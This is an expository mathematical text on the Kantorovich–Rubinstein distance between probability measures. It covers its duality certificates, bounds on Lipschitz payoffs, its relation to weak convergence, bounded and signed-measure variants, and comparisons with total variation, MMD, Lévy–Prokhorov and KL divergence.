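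The criterion also determines f between the ends of a shipment. Suppose z lies on a shortest route from x to y, so that d(x, z) + d(z, y) = d(x, y). If f falls by d(x, y) from x to y, it must fall by d(x, z) from x to z, because it can fall by at most d(z, y) from z to y. On the line, an optimal plan therefore can't carry sand both ways across the same stretch, since f would have to decrease in both directions.

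### Certificates, and how computers find them

A plan gives an upper bound on the distance, and a 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound. If these bounds are equal, the plan and the function are both optimal, and we can check this without knowing how anyone found them.

The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1. Let μ be the uniform belief, and let ν put probability 1/2 on each endpoint. Sending every point to the nearer endpoint produces ν and moves the probability mass an average distance of 1/4. The function f(x) = min(x, 1 − x), the distance to the nearer endpoint, is 1-Lipschitz. Its expectation is 1/4 under μ and 0 under ν. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between μ and ν is therefore exactly 1/4.

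On the line, let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of μ and ν. A function attains the distance if it rises with slope 1 where G is above F, falls with slope 1 where F is above G, and stays level where they are equal. The difference between its expectations under μ and ν is then the area between F and G, which is the distance. In the three-point example, F is above G from 0 to 2, so we can take f(x) = −x.

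A certificate is useful even when the bounds don't quite meet. If a plan has a transport cost of 0.61 and a test function gives 0.59, the distance lies between these numbers, and the plan's cost is at most 0.02 above the minimum. Someone who needs only that much accuracy can stop looking for a better plan or test function.

Thorpe mentions standard linear programming algorithms as one way to solve finite problems. They give exact solutions, and many find the potentials along with the plan. For beliefs on 1,000 points, the plan has a million entries, while the test function that serves as the certificate has only a thousand values.

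Entropy-regularised methods are usually faster on large problems but give approximate answers. They subtract a small multiple η of the plan's entropy from its transport cost, which favours plans that spread the sand out. The best table then has the form π_ij = u_i · exp(−d_ij/η) · v_j for some positive numbers u_i and v_j. The computer finds these numbers by rescaling the rows to match μ, then the columns to match ν, and repeating until both sets of totals are right. The resulting plan's transport cost is usually somewhat above the minimum. We can bound the excess by setting ψ_j = η·log v_j and applying the c-transform, which gives a 1-Lipschitz function and therefore a lower bound on the original minimum.

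For beliefs about images, the table would be far too large, so a Wasserstein GAN uses a neural network as the test function f. Thickstun describes the training as a saddle-point problem, where training adjusts f to increase the difference in expectations and adjusts the image generator to reduce it. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the resulting difference is a lower bound on the distance, but without a matching plan, the gap between the two is unknown.

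### What the theorem says about payoffs

Suppose u gives the payoff for each outcome, and u is L-Lipschitz for some L > 0. Then u/L is 1-Lipschitz, and the easy half of the theorem gives

|E_μ[u] − E_ν[u]| ≤ L·W₁(μ, ν).

If a person uses μ to compute the expected value of an L-Lipschitz payoff when the truth is ν, their error is therefore at most L·W₁(μ, ν). On histories, discounted sums of bounded rewards are Lipschitz payoffs if the discount factor is at most γ. By the hard half of the theorem, no smaller bound holds for every L-Lipschitz payoff, because the error for L times a best test function is exactly L·W₁(μ, ν).

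In the three-point example, the payoff 5x has expectations 3.5 and 6.5, which differ by 3, exactly the bound of 5 × 0.6. The payoff x² is 3-Lipschitz on these points, since its steepest change is from 1 to 4 as x goes from 1 to 2. Its bound is therefore 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, but its expectations are 1.1 and 2.3, which differ by only 1.2.

The bound fails for a payoff with a jump. Let the payoff on the interval be 1 if the outcome is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and compare point masses at 0.5 and 0.5 − h. Their KR distance is h, but the expected payoffs differ by 1. A bound of the form L·W₁ would need L to be at least 1/h, so no finite L works for every h > 0.

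We can still say something about such a payoff if we allow the threshold to move a little. Replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at 0.5 − w to 1 at 0.5. The ramp is (1/w)-Lipschitz. Its value is 1 wherever the original payoff is 1, and it is zero below 0.5 − w. Applying the bound to the ramp gives

μ(x ≥ 0.5) ≤ ν(x ≥ 0.5 − w) + W₁(μ, ν)/w.

If the beliefs are 0.0001 apart and w = 0.01, the last term is 0.01. So the probability that μ gives to "at least 0.5" is at most one percentage point higher than the probability that ν gives to "at least 0.49". If ν puts a lot of probability just below 0.5, this bound only weakly constrains the probability that ν gives to "at least 0.5".

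Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions*, show what the restriction to Lipschitz payoffs means for a person's choices. Suppose someone ranking lotteries, which are beliefs about prizes, strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q. We replace a fraction λ of p with another lottery p′, and the same fraction of q with q′. Ok and Weaver require the preference to survive whenever λ < K/(K + W₁(p′, q′)), where K may depend on p and q but not on p′ and q′. The farther apart p′ and q′ are, the smaller λ must be to guarantee that the preference survives.

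A person who maximises the expectation of an L-Lipschitz utility function meets this condition. If p is better than q by δ in expected utility, then an advantage of (1 − λ)δ remains after the replacement, and the new parts can reduce it by at most λL·W₁(p′, q′). Solving for λ gives the condition with K = δ/L. Ok and Weaver also prove the converse. If the person can compare any two lotteries, the ranking meets this condition, and mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes their order, then some Lipschitz utility function represents the ranking. If the person can't compare every pair, the ranking corresponds to a set of Lipschitz utility functions, and one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

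### Beyond compact spaces

The theorem holds on every separable metric space, which is one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line is separable because the rational numbers form such a set. As before, both beliefs must have a finite expected distance to some fixed point, which is always true if the space is bounded. Ok and Weaver show that this condition holds exactly when every Lipschitz function has a finite expectation, so the same condition makes the right-hand side of the theorem well defined.

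On a separable space, the theorem equates the greatest lower bound on the cost with the least upper bound over test functions, but an optimal plan need not exist. If the space is also complete, meaning that sequences whose points get arbitrarily close to one another always converge, Villani's result guarantees an optimal plan. Thorpe shows that optimal potentials also exist, and the c-transform turns them into an optimal 1-Lipschitz function. One way to extend the proof to complete separable spaces uses the fact that any belief on them puts all but an arbitrarily small part of its probability on some compact set.

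If both beliefs are concentrated on finitely many points, the rest of the space doesn't matter, because the cost of a plan depends only on the distances between those points, and any 1-Lipschitz function on them extends to the whole space by the formula above. Rosendal (2025), in *Amenability, Optimal Transport and Abstract Ergodic Theorems*, works in this setting and traces its transport cost to Kantorovich and Rubinstein and also to a paper by Arens and Eells, which led mainly to the study of spaces of Lipschitz functions.

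For histories built from finitely many actions and observations, the compact version of the theorem is enough. With countably many possible observations, the space of histories is not compact, but it is complete, separable and bounded, so the theorem still holds for every pair of beliefs.

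## Why the distance captures weak convergence on compact spaces

By duality, W₁(μₙ, μ) is the largest gap between the expectations of a 1-Lipschitz function under μₙ and under μ. For the distance to tend to zero, these gaps must shrink for all 1-Lipschitz functions at a common rate. Weak convergence lets each function converge at its own rate, but it covers every bounded continuous function, including those, like the square root, that are not Lipschitz. On a compact metric space X, the two conditions are equivalent:

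W₁(μₙ, μ) → 0 exactly when μₙ converges weakly to μ.

### From distance to weak convergence

Suppose W₁(μₙ, μ) tends to zero. The bound on Lipschitz payoffs in the previous section shows that the expectations of a K-Lipschitz function under μₙ and μ differ by at most K·W₁(μₙ, μ), which also tends to zero.

For a continuous function f that is not Lipschitz, we look for a Lipschitz function close to it. Kravchenko (2024), in *Completeness of the Space of Separable Measures in the Kantorovich-Rubinshteĭn Metric*, uses the formula

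f_K(x) = max over t of (f(t) − K·d(x, t)).

On the interval, this means placing the peak of a tent with sides of slope K at every point of the graph of f and following the upper outline of all the tents. The outline is K-Lipschitz because each tent is. It never falls below f, because t = x is one of the choices.

f_K is also close to f when K is large. Since X is compact, f is bounded, say by M in absolute value, and uniformly continuous. So for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) and f(t) differ by at most ε for all x and t with d(x, t) < δ. If K ≥ 2M/δ, any t within δ of x contributes at most f(x) + ε to the maximum, and any other t contributes at most M − 2M = −M, which is no more than f(x). So f ≤ f_K ≤ f + ε everywhere, which means that the Lipschitz functions are dense in the continuous functions on X.

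Writing g for f_K, we have

|E_μₙ[f] − E_μ[f]| ≤ |E_μₙ[f] − E_μₙ[g]| + |E_μₙ[g] − E_μ[g]| + |E_μ[g] − E_μ[f]|.

The first and last terms are at most ε, because f and g are within ε of each other at every point. The middle term is at most K·W₁(μₙ, μ), which is below ε once n is large enough, so the sum is then at most 3ε. Since ε was arbitrary, E_μₙ[f] tends to E_μ[f].

The constant K usually has to grow as ε shrinks, so the expectation of f can converge more slowly than the distance. For the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, f_K replaces the steep part of the curve near 0 with a straight line of slope K. The line starts at height 1/(4K) and touches the curve at x = 1/(4K²), so f_K exceeds the square root by at most 1/(4K). If two beliefs are at KR distance W, their expectations of the square root differ by at most K·W + 1/(4K). This bound is smallest when K = 1/(2√W), where it equals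 √W. Point masses at 0 and h attain it, since they are at KR distance h and their expectations differ by √h. Two beliefs at a KR distance of 0.0001 can therefore have expectations that differ by 0.01.

Compactness simplifies this half of the proof, but the result holds on every metric space. For a bounded continuous f, Kravchenko's functions f_K still decrease to f at each point as K grows, though perhaps not uniformly. We have E_μₙ[f] ≤ E_μₙ[f_K], and the right-hand side tends to E_μ[f_K] as n grows, which is close to E_μ[f] when K is large. So for large n, E_μₙ[f] cannot exceed E_μ[f] by any fixed positive amount, and the same argument applied to −f shows that it cannot fall below E_μ[f] by a fixed amount either.

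### From weak convergence to distance

Now suppose that μₙ converges weakly to μ. The expectation of each 1-Lipschitz function then converges, but this alone does not make the distance small, because there are infinitely many such functions and each n could have a different one with a large gap between its expectations under μₙ and μ. This happens if we instead use all continuous functions with values between 0 and 1. On [0, 1], let μₙ be the point mass at 1/n and μ the point mass at 0. The gap tends to zero for any fixed continuous function, but for each n the function min(nx, 1) has a gap of 1. This function has slope n near 0, so the Lipschitz condition excludes it for n > 1.

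To show that the condition excludes every such case, fix a point x₀ and let 𝓛 be the set of 1-Lipschitz functions that are zero at x₀. These are enough to compute the distance, since constants do not affect the gap. The Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which the previous section used to find a best test function, shows that 𝓛 is compact when we measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference. For any ε > 0, there is therefore a finite list f₁, …, f_N in 𝓛 such that every function in 𝓛 is within ε of one on the list at every point of X. Replacing a function by its neighbour on the list changes each expectation by at most ε, and so changes the gap by at most 2ε. Hence, as *Functional Analysis* shows,

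W₁(μₙ, μ) ≤ 2ε + max over j of |E_μₙ[f_j] − E_μ[f_j]|.

The maximum is over finitely many functions, so it tends to zero by weak convergence. The distance is therefore eventually below 3ε, which completes the proof.

On the interval from 0 to 1, we can write down such a list. Cut the interval into m equal parts and consider the 2^m zigzag functions that start at 0 and either rise or fall with slope 1 on each part. Every 1-Lipschitz function f with f(0) = 0 is within 1/m of one of these zigzags. To find it, choose the direction on each part in turn that ends closer to f. With m = 10, the largest gap among the 1,024 zigzags gives the KR distance between any two beliefs on the interval to within 0.2. Getting within 0.02 this way would take 2^100 functions, so the list is useful for the proof but impractical for computation.

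This half of the theorem depends on the space. If X is unbounded, functions in 𝓛 can differ by arbitrarily large amounts far from x₀, so no finite list of functions approximates them all to within ε. If X is bounded but not compact, there may still be no such list, but Kravchenko avoids needing one by using Prokhorov's theorem. For any weakly convergent sequence on a complete separable space, some compact set has probability greater than 1 − ε under every belief in the sequence. On that set, a finite list is enough to approximate every function in 𝓛. Outside it, the functions are no larger than the diameter of X, so they add only a small multiple of ε to the gap.

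Kravchenko concludes that the KR distance captures weak convergence exactly when the diameter of X is finite. It therefore also captures weak convergence on the space of histories with countably many possible observations, which is not compact.

### The space of beliefs is compact

When X is compact, every sequence of beliefs on X has a weakly convergent subsequence by Prokhorov's theorem. By the equivalence above, this subsequence also converges in the KR distance, so ΔX is itself a compact metric space.

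On a compact space, we can prove the part of Prokhorov's theorem needed here by choosing subsequences repeatedly. Some countable list of continuous functions contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function on X. The expectations of the first function on the list are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence of the beliefs. Within that subsequence, we choose another along which the expectations of the second function also converge, and so on. We then form a single subsequence by taking the first belief from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on. Along this subsequence, the expectations of every function on the list converge. By the same three-epsilon estimate as before, the expectations of every continuous function converge too.

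The limits of the expectations assign a number to each continuous function. This assignment is linear, gives non-negative numbers to non-negative functions and gives 1 to the constant function 1. By the Riesz representation theorem, every such assignment is the expectation under some belief, and that belief is the limit.

Compactness also means that finitely many beliefs approximate all the others to any given accuracy. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, 92,378 beliefs put all their probability on the ten points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, in multiples of 0.1. Every belief on the interval is within 0.1 of at least one of these. Moving each bit of probability to the nearest of the ten points changes the belief by a distance of at most 0.05. Rounding the cumulative probabilities to the nearest tenth then adds at most 0.045, by the formula for the distance on the line.

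This fails for total variation. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are all at total variation distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges in that distance.

For a continuous payoff f, the expectation E_μ[f] depends continuously on μ, so it attains its minimum on every closed set of beliefs. The worst case over a credal set is therefore the expected payoff under one of its members. Proofs that optimal policies exist rely on this fact.

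A compact space is also complete, and Hutchinson used the completeness of a space of beliefs to construct probability distributions on fractals. For example, we can shrink any belief on the interval from 0 to 1 to a third of its size and place two copies, each with half the probability, in the left and right thirds of the interval. If f is 1-Lipschitz, its values on each shrunken copy change only a third as fast, so this operation reduces the KR distance between any two beliefs to at most a third of what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, every starting belief converges under repetition to the same limit, which spreads its probability evenly over the Cantor set. If we start from a point mass, the belief at every stage is at total variation distance 1 from the limit.

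Kravchenko points out a gap in Hutchinson's argument on unbounded spaces. Hutchinson considered only beliefs that assign probability 1 to some bounded region, and on an unbounded space these beliefs do not form a complete space. Kravchenko repairs the argument by including every belief with a finite expected distance to some fixed point, and proves that this larger space is complete exactly when X is complete.

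### Changing the metric on X

Weak convergence depends on the metric on X only through which functions are continuous. Two metrics with the same convergent sequences of points have the same continuous functions. If X is compact, their KR distances therefore have the same convergent sequences of beliefs. The history metrics for different γ are an example, since in each of them histories converge exactly when they agree for longer and longer.

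Changing γ can change which of two beliefs is closer to a third. Suppose the truth is a point mass on a history h. One hypothesis puts probability 1 on a history that first differs from h at step 5, so its distance from the truth is γ⁵. The other puts probability 0.9 on h and 0.1 on a history that differs at step 0, so its distance is 0.1 for every γ. With γ = 0.5, the first hypothesis is closer, at about 0.03. With γ = 0.9, its distance is about 0.59 and the second hypothesis is closer. A theorem that a learner's beliefs converge to the truth holds for every γ if it holds for one, but a ranking of hypotheses by their distance from the truth may depend on γ.

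With finitely many outcomes, there is a limit to how much the choice of metric matters. Let TV be the total variation distance between μ and ν, and let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest distances between different points. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves that

d_min · TV ≤ W₁(μ, ν) ≤ d_max · TV.

The least probability that a plan can move is the total variation distance, TV, and each part that moves travels between d_min and d_max, so the KR distance lies between d_min · TV and d_max · TV. In the earlier three-point example, TV is 0.3 and the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6. The KR distance equals the upper bound, 0.6, because the direct plan moves all of the 0.3 as far as possible. An infinite compact space has distinct points arbitrarily close together, so there is no positive d_min and the lower bound no longer applies.

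### Probability that escapes to infinity

On an unbounded space, probability measures can converge weakly without converging in the KR distance. For example, on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … with their usual distance, let μₙ give probability 1 − 1/n to 0 and 1/n to n. If |f| ≤ M, the expectation of f under μₙ differs from f(0) by |f(n) − f(0)|/n, which is at most 2M/n, so μₙ converges weakly to the point mass at 0. But the KR distance between μₙ and that point mass is always 1, because probability 1/n has to move a distance of n. If we place the 1/n at n² instead, as in Kravchenko's version of the example, μₙ still converges weakly, but the KR distance grows without bound.

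The function f(x) = x has a gap of 1 for every n in the first example, but weak convergence ignores it because it is unbounded. (The bounded KR distance, which uses only test functions with values in [−1, 1], does tend to zero here.)

For the KR distance to tend to zero, the average distance from a fixed point must converge as well. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* gives the exact condition on complete separable spaces, for beliefs with a finite expected distance to a fixed point x₀. The KR distance W₁(μₙ, μ) tends to zero exactly when μₙ converges weakly to μ and

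E_μₙ[d(x, x₀)] → E_μ[d(x, x₀)].

In the first example, the expected distance from 0 is 1 for every n, but it is 0 under the limit. If μₙ gives n a probability of only 1/n², the expected distance and the KR distance to the limit are both 1/n, so both fall to zero.

We can replace the condition on averages with a condition on tails called uniform integrability. For every ε > 0, there must be a radius R such that outcomes farther than R from x₀ contribute at most ε to the expected distance under every μₙ. Afonin and Bogachev (2022), in *Kantorovich Type Topologies on Spaces of Measures and Convergence of Barycenters*, prove that this condition is enough by capping each function in 𝓛 at R and −R. Weak convergence makes the gaps of the capped functions uniformly small. Capping changes a function only at points farther than R from x₀, and by no more than d(x, x₀), so it changes each expectation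 by at most about ε. On a compact space, the condition holds because we can take R to be the diameter.

### Which events converge

Even on a compact space, when distributions converge weakly, the probability of an event need not converge to its probability under the limit. The point masses at 1/n converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but the probability that the outcome is exactly 0 is 0 for every n and 1 under the limit.

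The portmanteau theorem describes which jumps are possible. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and open if its complement is closed. If μₙ converges weakly to μ, then

- lim sup μₙ(F) ≤ μ(F) for every closed set F, and
- lim inf μₙ(U) ≥ μ(U) for every open set U.

So a closed event can gain probability in the limit, as {0} does in the example, but not lose it, and the reverse holds for an open event. The probability of an event that is both open and closed therefore converges.

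On the interval from 0 to 1, the only such events are the whole interval and the empty set. The space of histories has many more, because every event fixed by finitely many steps is both open and closed. Suppose the first k steps settle whether an event A happens, as they do for "the observation at step 3 is 1" when k = 4. If one history is in A and another is not, they must differ somewhere in steps 0 to k − 1, so they are at least γ^(k−1) apart. The function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/γ^(k−1), and

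|μₙ(A) − μ(A)| ≤ W₁(μₙ, μ) / γ^(k−1).

With γ = 1/2 and a KR distance of 0.001, the probabilities of an event fixed by the first five steps differ by at most 0.016. For the first ten steps, the bound is 0.512, which is too weak to be much use.

Conversely, if the probability of every event fixed by finitely many steps converges to its probability under μ, then μₙ converges weakly to μ. When there are finitely many actions and observations, a continuous function of histories is uniformly continuous, so for any ε > 0 it is within ε of a function that depends only on the first k steps, for some k. That function takes finitely many values, and its expectation is the sum of those values weighted by the probabilities of events fixed by the first k steps.

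The probability of an event that depends on the whole future can still jump in the limit. In the earlier example of an environment whose observations switch from 0 to 1, let μₙ be the belief when the switch comes at step n. As n grows, these beliefs converge to certainty that the observation is always 0. The event "a 1 appears at some step" is open, and it has probability 1 under every μₙ but probability 0 in the limit. If every belief in a convergent sequence gives a closed event probability at least 0.99, the limit does too. The converse fails, because the closed event "no 1 ever appears" has probability 1 in the limit but probability 0 under every μₙ.

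## Bounded variants, other distances, and signed measures

Weak convergence tests beliefs only with bounded functions, while the KR distance allows 1-Lipschitz functions that grow as large as the space permits. The bounded KR distance adds a limit on their size:

W_b(μ, ν) = sup |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f with values in [−1, 1].

Appel and Kosoy use this version in their posts on infra-Bayesianism and call it the KR metric. For two point masses at distance h, it equals the smaller of h and 2, because a test function takes values between −1 and 1, which differ by at most 2.

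### How much the bound changes

Let D be the diameter of X. For any two beliefs on X,

W_b(μ, ν) ≤ W₁(μ, ν) ≤ max(1, D/2) · W_b(μ, ν).

The left inequality holds because the bounded distance uses fewer test functions. For the right one, any 1-Lipschitz function f has values in an interval of length at most D. Subtracting the midpoint of that interval shifts the values to between −D/2 and D/2, and the difference in expectations stays the same because both beliefs have total probability one. If D ≤ 2, the shifted function already lies in [−1, 1], so the two distances are equal. If D > 2, dividing the shifted function by D/2 brings it into [−1, 1] and divides the difference in expectations by D/2. The constant is the best possible, since two point masses at distance D > 2 have KR distance D and bounded KR distance 2.

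The space of histories has diameter 1, because γ^t is at most 1. For beliefs about histories, then, the two distances are the same.

On a larger space, the bounded KR distance is the KR distance with d(x, y) replaced by the smaller of d(x, y) and 2. The 1-Lipschitz functions for this capped metric are the 1-Lipschitz functions for d whose values span at most 2, and we can shift each of them into [−1, 1]. In the earlier example on the whole numbers, the belief that gives probability 1/n to the point n and the rest to 0 is always at KR distance 1 from the point mass at 0. For n ≥ 2 its bounded KR distance from that point mass is 2/n, which goes to zero, matching the weak convergence of these beliefs. On every separable metric space, whatever its diameter, beliefs converge in the bounded KR distance exactly when they converge weakly. *Large Deviations and Convexity Transition for the Multidimensional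 Elephant Random Walk* (2026) uses the bounded distance on the infinite grid of points with whole-number coordinates.

### Measures with different totals

The bound on f matters more when the two measures have different totals, as happens in infra-Bayesianism. When an agent updates on an observation, it drops the histories that contradict the observation. It doesn't rescale each remaining measure to total one, because the measure's total is the probability of the observation under that belief. In the example of the bird and the levers, the opening "lever 1, no seeds" had probability 0.05, so the remaining measure has total 0.05. Another belief might leave a total of 0.2.

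No coupling of these two measures exists, because a transport plan must use all the mass of one to produce exactly the other, and their totals differ by 0.15. The formula with test functions also fails if the functions are unbounded. Any constant function c is 1-Lipschitz, and its integrals under the two measures differ by 0.15·c, which grows without limit as c increases. *Computational Optimal Transport* points out that the supremum over all 1-Lipschitz functions is infinite unless the totals match. If the functions' values are restricted to [−1, 1], the integrals of a constant function differ by at most 0.15.

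Piccoli, Rossi and Tournus (2019), in *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures, with application to nonlocal transport equation*, describe the bounded distance as a transport problem in which we may also throw sand away or bring in more. Moving a unit of sand costs the distance it travels, and removing or adding a unit costs 1. In symbols,

W_b(μ, ν) = min (|μ − μ′| + |ν − ν′| + W₁(μ′, ν′)).

Here μ′ is the part of μ that we move, ν′ is the part of ν that we build from it, and the two parts have equal totals. The first two terms are the amounts of sand removed and added.

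Suppose μ puts mass 1 at the point 0 and ν puts mass 1/2 at the point 0.4. Moving half of μ's mass to 0.4 adds 0.2, and removing the other half adds 0.5, for a total of 0.7. The function f(x) = 1 − x shows that no plan on the interval from 0 to 1 has a smaller total, because its integrals against μ and ν are 1 and 0.3, which differ by 0.7. The transport version also explains the cap at 2. Removing a unit of mass in one place and adding a unit in another gives a total of 2, which is less than the total for moving the unit farther than a distance of 2.

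Terjék (2021), in *Families of extensions of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein and Lipschitz norms*, places this distance in a family of distances that combine the work of moving sand and the amount left over in different ways. Adding the two gives the bounded KR distance. Taking the larger of the two gives a distance whose test functions have a Lipschitz constant and greatest absolute value that sum to at most 1. For point masses at distance h, this distance is 2h/(2 + h). It is at most the bounded KR distance and at least half of it, because halving any test function for the bounded KR distance brings that sum to at most 1.

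The names for these distances vary between authors. Terjék calls the variant with the joint limit the Fortet–Mourier distance, while *Computational Optimal Transport* calls it the Dudley metric. Afonin and Bogachev use "Fortet–Mourier" for the bounded KR distance, which other authors call the flat norm or the bounded-Lipschitz norm. All of these have the same convergent sequences, but reusing a numerical bound requires checking which functions the author allows.

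### Distances defined by test functions

We can define a distance from any class 𝓕 of functions by taking the largest difference in expectation over the class:

d_𝓕(μ, ν) = sup |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|, over all f in 𝓕.

Probabilists call such a distance an integral probability metric. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality because the gap for each function has both properties. Enlarging the class of functions never decreases the distance. If the class is too small, two different beliefs can be at distance zero.

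The total variation distance is the largest difference between the expectations of a function under the two probabilities, taken over all measurable functions with values in [0, 1]. A function that is 1 on the event where the two probabilities differ most and 0 elsewhere attains this maximum. If we allow values in [−1, 1] instead, the distance doubles. Every test function for the bounded KR distance belongs to this wider class, so the bounded KR distance is at most twice the total variation distance, even on unbounded spaces.

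Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a symmetric function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. For any points x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ, the sum Σ a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j) must not be negative. The test functions are the combinations Σ a_i k(x_i, ·) for which this sum is at most 1, together with their limits. For this class, the supremum has an explicit formula:

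MMD(μ, ν)² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where we draw x and x′ from μ and y and y′ from ν, all independently. Statisticians like this distance because they can estimate it by averaging the kernel over pairs of samples. The KR distance requires them to search for a plan or a test function.

Which differences the MMD can detect depends on the kernel. On the interval from 0 to 1, the kernel k(x, y) = xy gives only the test functions f(x) = ax with |a| ≤ 1, so the MMD is the absolute difference between the two beliefs' means. The point mass at 1/2 and the belief that puts probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 1 have the same mean, so the MMD between them is zero, although their KR distance is 1/2. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (2020) studies which kernels capture weak convergence, and warns that results can be invalid when the kernel does not capture it.

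A characteristic kernel is one whose MMD is zero only between equal beliefs. On a compact space, the MMD of any continuous characteristic kernel tends to zero exactly when the beliefs converge weakly. *Towards Scalable Topological Regularizers* (2025) uses this fact to compare samples of data. If μₙ converges weakly to μ, the MMD tends to zero because its formula contains only expectations of continuous functions. Conversely, suppose the MMD between μₙ and μ tends to zero but μₙ does not converge weakly to μ. Since ΔX is compact, some subsequence converges weakly to a belief μ′ different from μ. Along that subsequence, the MMD between μₙ and μ′ also tends to zero, so the MMD between μ and μ′ is zero, which is impossible for a characteristic kernel.

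The exponential kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|) on the interval is characteristic, so its MMD has the same convergent sequences as the KR distance. But small values of the two distances are on quite different scales. For point masses at distance h, the KR distance is h and the MMD is √(2 − 2e^(−h)), which is about 0.14 when h = 0.01.

### Two distances of another kind

The Lévy–Prokhorov metric compares the probabilities of events but allows the events to grow a little. It is the smallest ε for which

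μ(B) ≤ ν(B^ε) + ε for every event B,

where B^ε contains every point within ε of B. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also give it a description in terms of couplings, which they credit to Strassen. It is the smallest ε for which some coupling has probability at most ε that the paired points are more than ε apart.

Writing P for this metric, Gibbs and Su prove that

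P(μ, ν)² ≤ W₁(μ, ν) ≤ (D + 1) · P(μ, ν).

The right-hand inequality holds because, with ε = P, some coupling moves at most ε of the probability farther than ε, and none of it farther than D. The average distance moved is therefore at most ε + Dε. The left-hand inequality follows from applying the ramp argument from the section on duality to every event, with a ramp of width √W₁. The left-hand inequality is sharp, since moving 1% of a point mass at 0 a distance of 0.01 gives a KR distance of 0.0001 and a P of 0.01.

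The same numbers show that no class of test functions gives this metric. Under any such class, a mixture of 99% ν and 1% μ is exactly 1% as far from ν as μ is. But the point mass at 0.01 is at distance P = 0.01 from the point mass at 0, and so is the mixture that puts 1% of its probability at 0.01 and the rest at 0.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. With finitely or countably many outcomes,

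KL(μ, ν) = Σ μ(x) · log(μ(x)/ν(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of μ from ν is infinite if μ gives positive probability to an outcome that ν rules out. It is not a metric, because it depends on the order of the two beliefs and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For a coin with probability 0.6 of heads compared with a fair one, the divergence is about 0.0201, using natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.1003 for these coins, and the actual distance is 0.1. If the KL divergence tends to zero, the beliefs therefore converge in total variation, and so also weakly. Weak convergence does not imply that the KL divergence tends to zero, since the point masses at 1/n converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but their divergence from it is infinite for every n.

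KL divergence also adds up over independent steps. A hundred tosses of these two coins give a divergence of about 2.01, and infinitely many tosses give an infinite divergence.

The last column of the table gives the value of each distance for two point masses that are h apart, with h between 0 and 1.

| Distance | How it compares two beliefs | Captures weak convergence? | Depends on the metric d? | Point masses at distance h |
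|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | functions with values in [0, 1] | no, it demands more, except on spaces such as finite ones | no | 1 |
| KR distance | 1-Lipschitz functions | yes, on separable spaces of finite diameter | yes | h |
| Bounded KR distance | 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1] | yes, on separable spaces | yes | h |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | functions built from a kernel | for some kernels | only through the kernel | √(2 − 2e^(−h)) for the exponential kernel |
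| Lévy–Prokhorov | events, enlarged by ε | yes, on separable spaces | yes | h |
| KL divergence | average log-ratio of probabilities | no, it demands more | no | infinite |

### Signed measures and the KR norm

The difference μ − ν of two beliefs gives each event A the number μ(A) − ν(A), which may be negative. This makes it a signed measure, the difference of two finite non-negative measures. For a signed measure m, we write m(f) for the integral of f. The KR norm is

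‖m‖ = sup m(f), over all 1-Lipschitz functions f with values in [−1, 1],

so the bounded KR distance between μ and ν is ‖μ − ν‖.

Every signed measure m splits into a positive part and a negative part that sit on disjoint sets. We call the sum of their total masses the size of m. For instance, the difference between unit point masses at two different points has size 2, however close the points are. The KR norm of m is never larger than its size.

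We can also read ‖m‖ as the transport cost of turning the positive part of m into the negative part. Piccoli and colleagues point out that any other way of writing m as a difference gives the same cost, because adding the same mass to both parts changes nothing. This property is special to costs proportional to distance. They give an example on the line with the signed measure δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃, where δ_x is the point mass at x. To compare it with δ₀, we move the negative term to the other side and transport δ₀ + δ₂ onto δ₁ + δ₃, which gives a distance of 2. The distance to δ₄ is also 2, and the direct distance from δ₀ to δ₄ is 4, so the triangle inequality holds. If we instead take the square root of the total squared distance, the two steps are √2 each, about 2.8 together, but the direct distance is still 4, so the triangle inequality fails.

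For beliefs on a compact space, the KR norm of the difference tends to zero exactly when the beliefs converge weakly. It would be natural to expect the same of signed measures, and *Computational Optimal Transport* states that the norm captures weak convergence on the whole space of measures. The following sequence on the interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample:

mₙ = n(δ_{1/n²} − δ₀).

Each mₙ has n units of positive mass and n units of negative mass, a distance 1/n² apart. Its KR norm is therefore n · 1/n² = 1/n, which tends to zero. But the integral of √x against mₙ is n · √(1/n²) = 1 for every n. The square root is continuous and bounded on the interval, so mₙ does not converge weakly to zero.

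The earlier proof for beliefs replaced a continuous function by a K-Lipschitz function within some small error. For the square root, that error was at most 1/(4K). Under a signed measure, the error counts in proportion to the size, which for mₙ is 2n. The argument therefore bounds the integral of √x by

2n · 1/(4K) + K · 1/n = n/(2K) + K/n.

Increasing K makes the first term smaller but the second larger. The best choice, K = n/√2, makes their sum √2 for every n. For two beliefs, the size of the difference is at most 2, so we can first choose K to make the error small, and then the second term shrinks with the norm while K stays fixed.

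### Cauchy sequences without a limit

Another defect of the KR norm is that the space of signed measures on the interval is not complete under it. Some Cauchy sequences, whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another, have no limit in the space.

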